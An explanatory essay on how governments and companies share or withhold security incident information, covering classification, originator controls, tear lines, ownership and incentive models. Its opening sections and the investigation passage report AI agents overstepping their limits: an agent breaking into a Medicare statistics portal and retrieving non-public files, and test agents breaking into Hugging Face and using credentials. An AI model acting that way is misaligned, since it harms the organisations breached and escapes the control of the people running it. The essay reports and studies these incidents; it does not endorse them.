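# Sharing security incident information between agencies: compartmentalisation, ownership and the lessons for AI

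## What is incident information, and who controls it?

A security incident is an event that harmed, or could have harmed, the security of systems, information or people. The organisation that learns of an incident is often not the one that has to act on it. A spy agency may hear of a planned attack on a bank, or a software company may find a flaw in a product that hospitals use. Governments have tried for decades to get this information to those who need it, using secrecy rules that set who may see it and reporting laws that set whom the holder must tell. Lawmakers have recently begun to extend the reporting laws to companies that develop AI.

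On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The American company OpenAI was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had a record of the intrusion by 12 August. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, heard nothing until OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. For four weeks, OpenAI had information that Services Australia needed about a vulnerability in the portal and an agent that had already exploited it.

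OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). There was a further delay on the Australian side, where the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public, and the responsible minister admitted that staff checked it once a day (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

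### What the information consists of

Incident information covers what happened, how, who was affected, what weakness was involved, and how the incident was discovered. In the Medicare case, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. The weakness was a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The victim was Services Australia, and OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. OpenAI discovered the incident through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI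 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Different people need different parts of the information about an incident. Services Australia most needed to know the weakness, which it could fix without knowing why the agent had gone looking. An AI regulator would care more about the agent's conduct, and about the fact that this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Some parts also do the holder more harm than others if revealed. How the holder found out is often the most harmful, because a spy agency that explains how it learned of an attack may lose its source, and a company that does so exposes how it monitors its own systems. A holder can therefore share everything, nothing or only some parts. *Withholding* means not passing on information that another body could use, and *selective disclosure* means passing on only part of it.

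Sometimes no single organisation holds all the information about an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from an OpenAI conference talk. OpenAI had investigated its agents' behaviour and contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked. It then heard that those credentials were no longer valid because the attacker had used them, and learned only then that its own agents were the attacker. Hugging Face had the victim's records and OpenAI had the intruder's, and neither set was enough to explain the incident.

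### Reporting, sharing and response

Writers often use "reporting" and "sharing" interchangeably. The most useful attempt to separate them for AI is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

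In its scheme, an *incident report* is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, and usually a law or an agreement requires it. *Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of knowledge about threats, weaknesses and incidents, normally before anything in particular has gone wrong. It depends on trust, because people stop contributing once they expect a fine or a lawsuit. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

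| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
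| Parties | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Two days later the Frontier Model Forum presented the same scheme at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, and described response as running in two or more directions.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia does not fit neatly into any category. It read like a tip about a "security vulnerability" from a stranger who had found a flaw, but it was notice of an incident from the company whose agent had got in. Staff could not begin to respond until someone had read the email and understood this. They opened it on Friday 11 September and began checking the flaw the following Monday. Staff check the mailbox once a day, which supports the Forum's warning that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

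The Forum's scheme would leave lesser events, including many *near misses* (events that could have caused harm but did not), to voluntary sharing, which is a preference as much as a definition. The Forum argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury the useful reports and make companies less willing to volunteer early warnings. Its members are among the companies that would have to file reports, though the argument may still be right. Whoever draws the line between a reportable incident and a near miss also decides how much a regulator sees, and careful wording cannot settle how much that should be.

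### Who may see a secret

When a government holds incident information, secrecy rules determine who can receive it. An invented case illustrates the main rules. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency's source inside a criminal group reports that the group has found a way into the software that runs hospital pharmacies. A police analyst at a different agency is investigating the same group.

A *clearance* is official permission, granted after a background investigation, to see secret information up to a given level. The analyst holds one at the level of the source's report, so the government trusts her with such material, but her clearance alone does not entitle her to read this report.

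*Need to know* is the rule that a cleared person may see only the secrets their task requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011) describes it as a work-related requirement, as opposed to general curiosity. The analyst meets it because the group is her case, but a colleague with the same clearance who works on tax fraud does not.

A *compartment* is a body of secret information that only people on an access list may read. It is an extra control within a level of secrecy, not a higher level. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) makes this point about American compartments. If the agency keeps its source's reports in a compartment, the analyst cannot read them until someone adds her to the list, even if she clearly needs them.

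*Originator control* is the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the agency that produced it. An American agency may ordinarily give another agency's classified report to anyone cleared who needs it, but not if the report carries the originator-control marking, ORCON. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its *Application of Dissemination Controls* also bars recipients from taking investigative, operational or legal action on marked information without the originator's advance permission. So the analyst, though now on the list and reading the report, may not warn the hospitals or seek an arrest until the first agency agrees. Copying the key facts into her own memo does not help, because under ODNI's *ICD 710* the marking follows the information into any new document unless the originator consents.

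The agency's rules help protect its source. If the group learns what the hospitals have heard, it may work out who talked, and the source may die. But the rules also leave the hospitals exposed while the agency decides, and nobody at the hospitals knows there is anything to ask for.

### Ownership

None of these rules makes the information the agency's property. In 2005, a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) argued in *Information sharing* that the information agencies collect belongs to the US government, and that officials only hold it in trust. It objected to the word "sharing" because the word suggests that the agency that collects information owns it and may choose whether to let others have it. The Commission also found that, in practice, collectors "continue to control access to the information they generate" under unclear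 rules, and that no system held them to account for withholding information wrongly.

In this field, *ownership* means the practical power to decide who else sees the information, whatever the legal title. That power can survive a change in official doctrine. In January 2009 the Director of National Intelligence instructed agencies to behave as "stewards" with a "responsibility to provide", which the Congressional Research Service treats as the formal victory of sharing over secrecy. But stewards still control access, and the later ORCON guidance still lets the originator refuse to share, provided that it gives a written reason and the recipient can appeal.

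A company has the same power over its own logs, and fewer people are entitled to overrule it. It holds the records on its own servers, and outsiders have no claim to them unless a statute, a contract or a court gives them one. Trade secret law also gives the company a reason to refuse, because it protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it only if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that shares logs revealing how it trains or tests a model, without a promise of confidentiality, risks losing that protection.

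Legal privilege lets a company refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers and, in the United States, much of what it prepares because it expects to be sued. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a log does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it. The lawyer's explanation of the log may well be privileged, though, and an outsider facing millions of lines of machine output may find that explanation more useful than the log.

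The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much control a company can keep while cooperating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the three investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI set the period under study, which left out earlier episodes during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. The investigators could request datasets but could not pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report, and it used that right on a passage about how it had trained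 and used that model, citing "IP" (intellectual property, which includes trade secrets).

The three investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent and did not complain of obstruction. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and talked to nine researchers. They also said that, apart from the redactions noted in their text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. METR still wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company controls access to all of these, and OpenAI could set its terms without a court ruling because only it had the data.

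### Four directions

How much ownership matters depends on who is asking for the information. Equal agencies can't give each other orders, so a refusal stands until a common superior overturns it. In the United States that superior is the Director of National Intelligence, who hears appeals when an originator refuses to release ORCON material. Information can also be delayed without any refusal. Services Australia took five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre about OpenAI's email, and most of that time, including a weekend, passed before its staff began checking whether the flaw was real.

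When information passes *from company to regulator*, the law can compel disclosure, and the regulator can often punish the company for what it discloses. This combination occurs only in this direction. The regulator still depends on the company for the facts, so it may never learn of an incident that the company does not recognise or does not classify as reportable.

*Between competitors* there is usually no duty to share. Rivals can gain from each other's warnings, since an attack on one AI company's safeguards will often work on another's, but sharing also risks giving away trade secrets or breaching antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. To address these risks, the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025. It limits sharing to information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for safety and security.

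The obstacle to sharing *from government to victim* is that the victim seldom has a clearance. The WMD Commission pointed out that solutions that work in a classified world cannot serve local authorities, regulators and private companies. But the hospitals in the invented case need to know about the weakness, not the source, and ODNI tells agencies that use the ORCON marking to separate the substance of a report from its sources and methods so that the substance can be shared more widely. The Medicare case reversed the usual roles, because OpenAI, a private company, held the secret and Services Australia, a government agency, was the victim. OpenAI's message went to the public mailbox. OpenAI was not reporting to a regulator, and Services Australia was not an agency of equal standing that could ask for the file.

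Competing explanations for why organisations don't share incident information predict different things. If secrecy rules are the main obstacle, information should have moved freely once the United States loosened those rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the main obstacle is fear of punishment, companies and individuals should report more where the law offers a *safe harbour*, a promise within stated limits not to use a report against whoever filed it, or where reports go to a *neutral recipient* that has no power to punish. If the main obstacle is that recipients cannot act on what they receive, neither looser secrecy rules nor protection for those who report will do much good alone. The intelligence cases, aviation and cybersecurity provide evidence on all three explanations. AI is a harder case, because a single company can cause an incident, hold the only logs of it, and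 compete with the companies that most need to learn from it.

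## Why do agencies and companies withhold information?

The United States loosened its rules on sharing information after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but information still did not move freely. Congress allowed prosecutors to give intelligence agencies material from wiretaps and grand juries (the panels that decide whether to bring criminal charges). It also told federal agencies to exchange information about threats to the country, and in 2004 it created an "information sharing environment" with a manager in charge. In 2009 the inspector general of the ODNI found that a culture of protecting "turf" remained a problem, with "few, if any, consequences for failure to collaborate".

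The law professor Nathan Sales, who had worked on information sharing at the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, cites that finding in *Share and Share Alike* (2010). He explains it by arguing that reformers removed legal barriers without giving agencies any reason to share. Presidents and Congress want agencies to share because pooled information produces better assessments, but the disadvantages of sharing fall on the agencies, and most of the article tries to identify them.

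### What an agency loses by sharing

Sales treats an intelligence agency as a kind of firm. It gathers raw information, turns it into finished assessments and supplies them to one customer, the President and the senior officials around him. In return, it receives a budget and prestige. Prestige brings agencies two things they want, *influence* over what senior officials decide and the *autonomy* to pursue their own priorities without interference.

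Agencies can withhold information because they compete for influence. Analysts regard a place in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence digest the President receives each morning, as a crowning achievement, and agencies compete for its limited space. If the FBI gives the CIA a report and the CIA turns it into an item for the brief, the CIA gets the credit. The President's attention is also limited, so when the CIA gains influence, the FBI loses roughly as much.

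This changes how an agency judges a swap. Suppose the CIA and the FBI consider exchanging files, and the FBI's files are worth *B* to the CIA while the CIA's files are worth *C* to the FBI. A private company would accept the exchange if *B* were greater than zero, because it would be better off. The CIA needs *B* to be greater than *C*. If *B* were 5 and *C* were 8, for example, both agencies would produce better work, but the CIA would still refuse. In practice the CIA knows neither number, because it has not seen the FBI's files and cannot tell how useful its own files would be to the FBI. Sales thinks that agencies facing this uncertainty assume the worst, and he expects them to be most reluctant to share with direct competitors.

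An agency that wants to keep its autonomy has a reason to hide even the existence of a case. Sales imagines an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who is spying for Russia. The FBI would want to arrest and prosecute him, while the CIA would want to leave him in place and use him to feed Moscow false information. Whichever agency found him first would have a reason not to tell the other, since telling it would give it a say in the case. A similar conflict arose in October 1942, when officers of the CIA's wartime predecessor broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. The FBI found out, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent agents in a car with its siren on to arrest them.

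### Trade secrets, refusals to deal and careers

Sales then borrows three ideas from the study of private firms, and each suggests a different remedy.

An agency's information resembles a trade secret. An intelligence report gives an agency influence only while other agencies lack it, just as a recipe earns a restaurant money only while other restaurants lack it. Much like an owner, the agency can use its information, trade it or deny others access to it. It can even share the information without losing control, because an originator-control marking restricts further sharing, as a confidentiality clause in a contract does.

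Sales opposes enforcing the WMD Commission's view that information belongs to the whole government, because agencies that got nothing for their reports would collect less. He would rather copy patent law, which protects an inventor only after the invention becomes public. An agency would earn credit only for information it had entered in a central register, or at least summarised in an index that analysts at other agencies could search. The President's Daily Brief could exclude anything unregistered. Other agencies could then use the information without asking permission if they paid, as broadcasters can with some copyrighted music.

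It is hard to say how one agency could compensate another for sharing information. Budgets reflect years of work, so nobody can trace a share of next year's money to one report. Footnotes already credit other agencies, but agencies still withhold information. Sales suggests that agencies could buy and sell reports for cash, but points out that the buyer would be bidding for something it had not read.

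Sales also compares withholding information to a "refusal to deal" in antitrust law, in which a powerful company declines to supply a rival in order to protect its market. His example is Microsoft, which threatened to cancel the Apple version of its Office software to strengthen its position in web browsers. Intelligence has one buyer and a handful of sellers, and no new seller can enter without an act of Congress. The National Security Agency dominates assessments based on intercepted foreign communications as long as other agencies cannot see its transcripts. Agencies can also agree to stay out of each other's markets. Sales includes certain deals with foreign services here, such as an FBI promise to MI5, the British security service, not to pass MI5's information to other American agencies. Such a promise keeps MI5 cooperative and also protects the FBI from competition at home.

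Sales proposes a regulator with real powers over information sharing, like those that enforce antitrust law. The manager of the information sharing environment could set policy but had almost no means of enforcing it. Under Sales's proposal, the manager could demand withheld reports, cut the budgets of agencies that withheld without good reason and block promotions. Agencies could bring complaints against each other, and the first to confess to a market-sharing arrangement would escape punishment. Sales sees two weaknesses in this. An agency cannot complain about a report it does not know exists, and the head of a powerful agency who disliked a ruling could appeal directly to the President.

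Individual analysts may also risk more than they gain by sharing information. An analyst who gives a report to another agency may be thanked, but she gets the blame if that agency leaks it or uses it to outshine her own. An FBI supervisor in the 1990s warned that sharing could be a "career stopper". An FBI analyst who correctly predicted that one of the future September 2001 hijackers might take part in an attack appears to have received no reward.

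Vague laws make this caution worse. A federal statute makes it a crime to pass on a company's confidential information unless the law authorises it, and officials often cannot tell whether it does, so they share less than they legally could. Similar caution was partly behind the wall, the rules that kept intelligence investigators and criminal investigators apart until late 2001. The Justice Department acknowledged that its restrictions went further than the law required. But those restrictions do not fully explain why information was withheld, and blaming the department's 1995 memoranda alone is an oversimplification, according to a 9/11 Commission staff study described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Wall*.

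To encourage individual officials to share information, Sales proposes cash rewards and promotions, clearer statutes, and Justice Department legal opinions that would protect officials who relied on them. He also suggests rating analysts by how often colleagues at other agencies cite their work. Academics send their articles to rivals because they want to be cited.

### One officer's sums

The 9/11 Commission had already described the imbalance in *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, a section of its 2004 report. Officials risked criminal, civil and internal penalties for sharing information wrongly, but could expect few rewards for sharing it well and faced "no punishments for not sharing information".

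Suppose an officer holds a report that another agency could use. The figures here are invented. If she shares the report, each of three outcomes has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Withholding it counts as zero for her and for the public.

| What follows from sharing | Officer's gain or loss | Officer's average | Public's gain or loss | Public's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient uses the report to stop an attack | +$10,000 | +$10 | +$500 million | +$500,000 |
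| The report leaks and the source is lost | −$300,000 | −$300 | −$50 million | −$50,000 |
| Sharing turns out to break a rule | −$100,000 | −$100 | −$1 million | −$1,000 |
| Total | | −$390 | | +$449,000 |

On average the officer loses $390 by sharing, and the public gains $449,000. A sense of duty may still lead her to share against her own interest.

The example also gives an idea of how large the rewards or penalties would have to be. To make sharing worthwhile through rewards alone, the agency would have to raise her prize for a stopped attack from $10,000 to $400,000. Punishing her for withholding would be even harder. If investigators traced one in ten missed attacks back to a withheld report, the penalty would have to reach $3.9 million to outweigh the risks of sharing, and no government can collect that from someone on an ordinary salary.

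Reducing what an officer stands to lose by sharing is much cheaper. If the law were clear enough that she didn't risk breaking a rule, and the agency promised not to blame officers for leaks when they had followed procedure, she would come out $10 ahead. The promise must cover only officers who followed procedure, because an officer who could never be blamed for a leak would have less reason to be careful.

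Fear of a catastrophe does not push officials to share information, even though agencies that fail to prevent an attack tend to lose money and powers afterwards. Sales argues that this is because those losses are spread across the whole agency, while the consequences of a bad decision to share fall on the person who made it. He allows that a crisis can reverse the balance, because officials fear looking timid more than looking reckless when an attack seems imminent. He thinks this may be why they were unusually willing to share in the summer of 2001.

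### When does sharing pay for a company?

A company's success is easier to measure than an agency's, and economists have formally modelled when rival companies will share information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, start with two firms. Each spends *x* on security and loses *L* if an attacker gets in. The probability of a breach, *P*, falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar reduces it by less. It also falls when the other firm shares what it has learned from its own spending. Each firm tries to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, *P × L + x*.

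Suppose first that an outside body sets how much each firm shares and can enforce it. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose also that each firm would spend $100 alone, and that each now shares half of what it learns (these figures are invented too). Both cut their spending by a third, to about $67, and each still has $100 worth of protection because it receives about $33 worth from the other.

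But each firm stops spending on security when the next dollar no longer pays for itself, even though that dollar would also have protected its partner. Economists call this free-riding, and it leaves both firms spending too little. In a more general version of the model, sharing can even make security worse. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs it, but the model does not count harm to outsiders such as its customers.

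The result changes when the firms can choose how much to share. If one firm shares more, its partner relies on that information and spends less on security, so the partner has less to share in return and the first firm's costs rise. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share anything, even though both would gain if someone made them share.

One proposed solution is for the organisation through which firms share information to charge each member for the breaches that other members suffer, and refund a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then bear the cost of other members' breaches as well as its own, and would share information accordingly. But the organisation would have to know how likely each member was to suffer a breach and how much one would cost, which are among the facts that companies least like to reveal.

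The model leaves out the crudest motive for withholding information, that a company may profit when its rival suffers a breach. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) add competition and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two companies that sell similar products choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices.

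A company that shares information about its breaches loses customers if the news leaks out. But sharing with a rival can also attract customers to both companies, because buyers trust the products more when they know that the makers are pooling what they learn. If this gain is large enough, both companies share some information, and when one shares more, the other does too. Sharing also lets the rival raise its prices, because its customers are more confident, and the first company can then raise its own.

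Gal-Or and Ghose find that close competitors gain the most from sharing, because price-cutting hurts most when products are nearly interchangeable. Large companies gain more than small ones, since they spread the benefit over more sales. Companies left to themselves still share less than would be best for society. If they coordinate to maximise their joint profits, they share more, though still too little. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that companies must not be allowed to coordinate prices at the same time.

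All of this depends on customers noticing and caring what a company shares. If sharing makes a rival more attractive without helping the industry as a whole, companies in the model share nothing. A company may also benefit less from sharing when it cuts the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, because the rival can then lower its prices. The assumption about customers seems reasonable for the firms Gal-Or and Ghose have in mind, which sell security software to large corporations, but it is less obvious for a company whose customers can't find out what it shares.

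Both models are about rival companies, and the factors they consider, free-riding and customer confidence, don't directly explain a company's fear that a regulator will punish it for what it reports.

### Objections

Some withholding is right, and Sales agrees, although he takes for granted the general agreement that more sharing is desirable and asks why it does not happen. Sharing can endanger sources, and a leak of plans for an operation can let the suspect escape. In the worked example, if the source were worth $600 million to the public instead of $50 million, sharing the report would cost the public $101,000 on average, and the officer should keep it to herself. Her own expected loss from sharing would still be $390, so she would withhold in both cases, and we cannot tell from her decision alone whether it was right.

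Sales therefore wants somebody other than the agency to decide which refusals are justified. The 9/11 Commission proposed avoiding the conflict altogether by having agencies separate facts from sources in every report, as ODNI now tells them to do with ORCON material. Readers could then ask for more detail, and agencies would record who asked. This method fails when only a few people knew the fact, because the fact then reveals the source.

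Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote several books on intelligence reform, doubted that poor sharing was the main problem and argued that more sharing would not have prevented the agencies' failures. In 2005 he wrote that the Commission's own report identified "no current impediments" to the flow of information about Islamist terrorism among the intelligence agencies. But he also wrote that agencies tend to hoard information because it gives them power, and in 2006 he described information sharing as "going nowhere".

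Richard Posner's 2005 book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* argues that the limits on stopping such attacks have probably already been reached, according to Anderson's (2005) summary in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*. Analysts have to interpret information, and they are likely to see what they already expect. More reports support more interpretations, and the right one looks obvious only after the attack. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy* (2008), a review of three of Posner's books, describes this argument as his most important contribution. It also reports that he opposed putting one official in charge of all intelligence because he thought this would slow information down and press everyone towards a single opinion, whereas separate agencies looking at the same evidence might catch each other's mistakes.

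In *Uncertain Shield*, a review of a later Posner book for the CIA's journal, Moskowitz (2006) agrees with Posner that most intelligence failures are not failures of organisation. But he thinks Posner leaves out the possibility that agencies could improve without becoming perfect. He asks what would change if every analyst and military command could see all aerial and satellite images at once, and he agrees with the WMD Commission on ownership.

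Moskowitz's argument is the stronger one for incidents. Posner was writing about attacks that had not happened yet, when it is hard to pick out the few reports that matter. A report that an intruder has already used a particular flaw in a particular website needs much less interpretation. In the Medicare case, Services Australia had no pattern to spot and only needed to be told what had happened.

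Sales himself lists many limits to the comparison between agencies and firms. Agencies have no prices and cannot go bankrupt. Their rewards arrive years late, and Congress may raise an agency's budget because of where its headquarters is. One could also treat the agencies as divisions of a single company, with the President as chief executive. Sales prefers to treat them as separate firms because the President is their customer as well as their boss. The choice matters because a chief executive can replace division heads who will not cooperate.

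A bigger weakness is that the theory can explain almost any refusal. Sales suggests that the CIA may have kept quiet about two of the future hijackers to keep the FBI from taking over the case, to avoid publicity that might annoy Saudi intelligence, or to try to recruit the men. He cites no document showing that anyone at the CIA reasoned this way, and the silence could also have been a simple mistake.

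### How strong is the evidence?

Sales calls his evidence anecdotal and his conclusions tentative, because so much of the record is secret. The economists also had limited evidence. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48% of respondents said they had notified nobody, and fewer than 10% had told an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body set up to receive such warnings. These figures are consistent with the prediction that companies free-ride, but they are equally consistent with companies fearing bad publicity or never having heard of the centres. Both the 2003 and 2005 papers end with a call for rigorous studies of how such organisations work in practice.

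The theories disagree in a way that a study could test. Sales expects agencies to share least with their closest competitors, because those competitors can do the most damage with what they learn. Gal-Or and Ghose expect companies to gain most from sharing with their closest competitors, as long as customers reward them for it. Customers can easily swap one leading AI developer's products for another's, so the two theories make opposite predictions about how much these developers will tell each other.

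## How do secrecy and ownership rules stop information from moving?

An officer who wants to share a secret report usually needs someone else's permission. In the invented pharmacy software case, the source's report has to get from the intelligence agency to the police analyst, and then to the hospitals and the company that makes the software. In the United States, ODNI writes most of the rules for this kind of sharing.

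### Marking the report

The agency that produces a report decides how secret it is. ODNI tells producers to choose the lowest suitable classification and the least restrictive controls, but producers have reasons to go higher. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) describes officials who raised the marking on reports that allies could already read, because readers take a more secret report more seriously. Corbett, a British officer, spent two years inside the US intelligence agencies working on sharing with allies, and Danoy was the US national intelligence manager for Europe.

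If the source is valuable, the agency may also put the report in a compartment. The WMD Commission complained in 2005 that compartments create "unknown islands of information", each run by a programme manager with their own security rules. An analyst who doesn't know a compartment exists can't ask for access to it.

ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009) tried to solve this problem by separating *discovery* from access. Discovery means learning that a report exists without necessarily seeing what it contains. Cleared analysts can search for reports held by other intelligence agencies, and each entry should describe a report well enough for them to judge whether it bears on their work. An analyst then asks for access from the report's *steward*, a senior official at the agency that holds it. The steward must presume that the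 analyst needs the report, whereas under the old need-to-know rule the holder of a secret had to make sure that the other person needed it. To refuse, the steward must show from specific facts that the risk of sharing significantly outweighs the need, or that a law or court order forbids it.

An agency head can still hide a report's existence if revealing it would endanger a source or an investigation, unless the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) overrules the decision. The largest agencies have review boards whose members can normally see even these hidden reports, and can request one for a colleague who doesn't know it exists. But only people who work for an intelligence agency can search for reports, so an FBI intelligence analyst might find the pharmacy report, but an analyst at a city police department could not look for it.

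### Getting the warning out

Suppose the police analyst obtains the report anyway, and it is marked ORCON (originator controlled). American agencies have used this marking since October 1975, and it soon caused "special concern", according to the CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*. She can share the report within her own organisation, but a request to send it further must name each proposed recipient and use.

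A *tear line* is a portion of a report that gives the substance without the source or method, at a lower classification where possible. Sending the hospitals only this portion could warn them. The name comes from paper reports, whose readers could tear off the less secret part. The full pharmacy report might read: "A member of the group who attended its meeting on 3 May said that they can enter through the software's update function." The tear line might read: "Criminals may be able to enter hospital pharmacy software through its update function. Source: potentially credible."

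ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires most ORCON reports about threats to come with a tear line. If an agency has not yet evaluated a threat, and its report identifies a particular American target or method of attack, the tear line must be unclassified, so the hospitals could read it without a clearance. But agencies may leave compartmented information out of a tear line. If the only evidence of the flaw is in a compartment, the hospitals might learn that criminals are interested in them but not that they should switch off the update function.

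Another set of markings applies if the software company is abroad. A report marked NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") cannot go to any foreign government without the producing agency's consent. A report marked REL TO can go to the countries listed on it. If a report produced after June 2010 has no such marking, a trained disclosure officer at an agency that receives it can approve its release without asking the producing agency. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* requires the officer to judge that the release would benefit the United States and that the recipient is likely to protect the information.

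These rules cover foreign governments and international organisations. A private foreign company qualifies only if the DNI decides that it does. Otherwise, a German software maker would have to get the information from the German government or an unclassified tear line.

On paper, the answers come fairly quickly:

| Request | Who answers | Routine limit | Urgent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on an ORCON report | The agency that produced it | 7 days | 24 hours |
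| Write a tear line | The agency that produced it | 7 days | 24 hours |
| Release a report to a foreign government | The producing agency, if the marking requires its consent | 7 working days | Faster, with no set limit |
| Overturn a refusal to share | Review boards from both agencies, then the DNI | 40 working days before the DNI receives the case | As soon as possible |

The 40 days are the sum of the deadlines in ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009). The steward has ten working days to refuse, and the analyst's review board has five to decide whether to contest the refusal. The two agencies' boards then have seven days to settle the dispute and three to send it on if they fail. A group at ODNI has fifteen days to check the file, but the DNI has no deadline.

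Officials can skip most of these rules when lives are at risk and an answer cannot wait eight hours. In such cases, the presidential order on classified information lets an agency head disclose a secret to people without clearance.

Even simple requests often take longer than the table suggests. Corbett and Danoy describe analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency who wanted to discuss a CIA or National Security Agency report with the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The analysts had to ask the agency that produced it whether it had already shared the report. Even when it had, confirmation often took weeks.

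### Being allowed to read it

Anyone who needs the full report also needs a clearance. The fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a government goal of 114, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the average wait had grown steadily since the 2022 fiscal year. It also checked records from seven agencies and found that 86% of their data on timeliness was inaccurate or incomplete, and that much of what Congress and the public had been told for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays.

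The government started building a new computer system for vetting in 2016 and planned to finish it in 2019. It now expects to finish in 2027 or the 2028 fiscal year, according to the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up* from a February 2026 House hearing. In June, the agency responsible for background checks said AI was cutting them from "months to hours" by making many tiny decisions and passing them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). After the check, an official still has to weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance.

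Under the principle of *reciprocity*, one agency should accept another's decision to clear a person without repeating the check, so that the person does not have to wait again. In January 2024 GAO reported that nobody had reliable data on how often this happens. About 70% of respondents to its survey named incomplete and inaccurate computer records as the most significant obstacle to reciprocity, according to Federal Times' *Federal agencies don't trust each other's security clearances* (2024). The records were spread across three databases, and agencies emailed spreadsheets to ODNI. MeriTalk also lists a lack of trust between agencies as an obstacle.

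Corbett and Danoy found that, among allies, officials usually have to send proof of a visitor's clearance six weeks before a meeting. Delays have kept people out of meetings they were supposed to attend.

A cleared reader also needs a secure room and a secure network. The US government keeps Secret material on one network and its most sensitive compartmented material on another, and a hospital ordinarily has access to neither. Even within government, Britain deliberately keeps its defence intelligence network separate from those of its spy agencies, which limits how much source material can pass between them.

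These requirements make it very hard to give a secret briefing to a private company. A company cannot clear its own staff, because a government agency has to sponsor them. If an agency sponsored the hospitals' security chief on the day the report arrived, she might wait nearly seven months for Top Secret clearance. She could then read about the flaw but could not explain it to an uncleared engineer. Everyone involved in the repair would need clearance, or the agency would have to write a tear line that the engineer could use. A good tear line is much quicker, and it also works for the thousands of hospitals with no cleared staff.

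### Should the producer decide?

At nearly every step, the agency that produced a report makes the first decision about who can see it. The WMD Commission thought this was the main mistake. It accepted that limiting access is often right, but argued that collectors "may systematically undervalue the need to share information" and so should not make the choice. Under its proposal, agencies would have to put all their intelligence into a shared system, and any agency that wanted to keep a report out would have to prove that this was clearly in the nation's interest. The Director of National Intelligence would control access.

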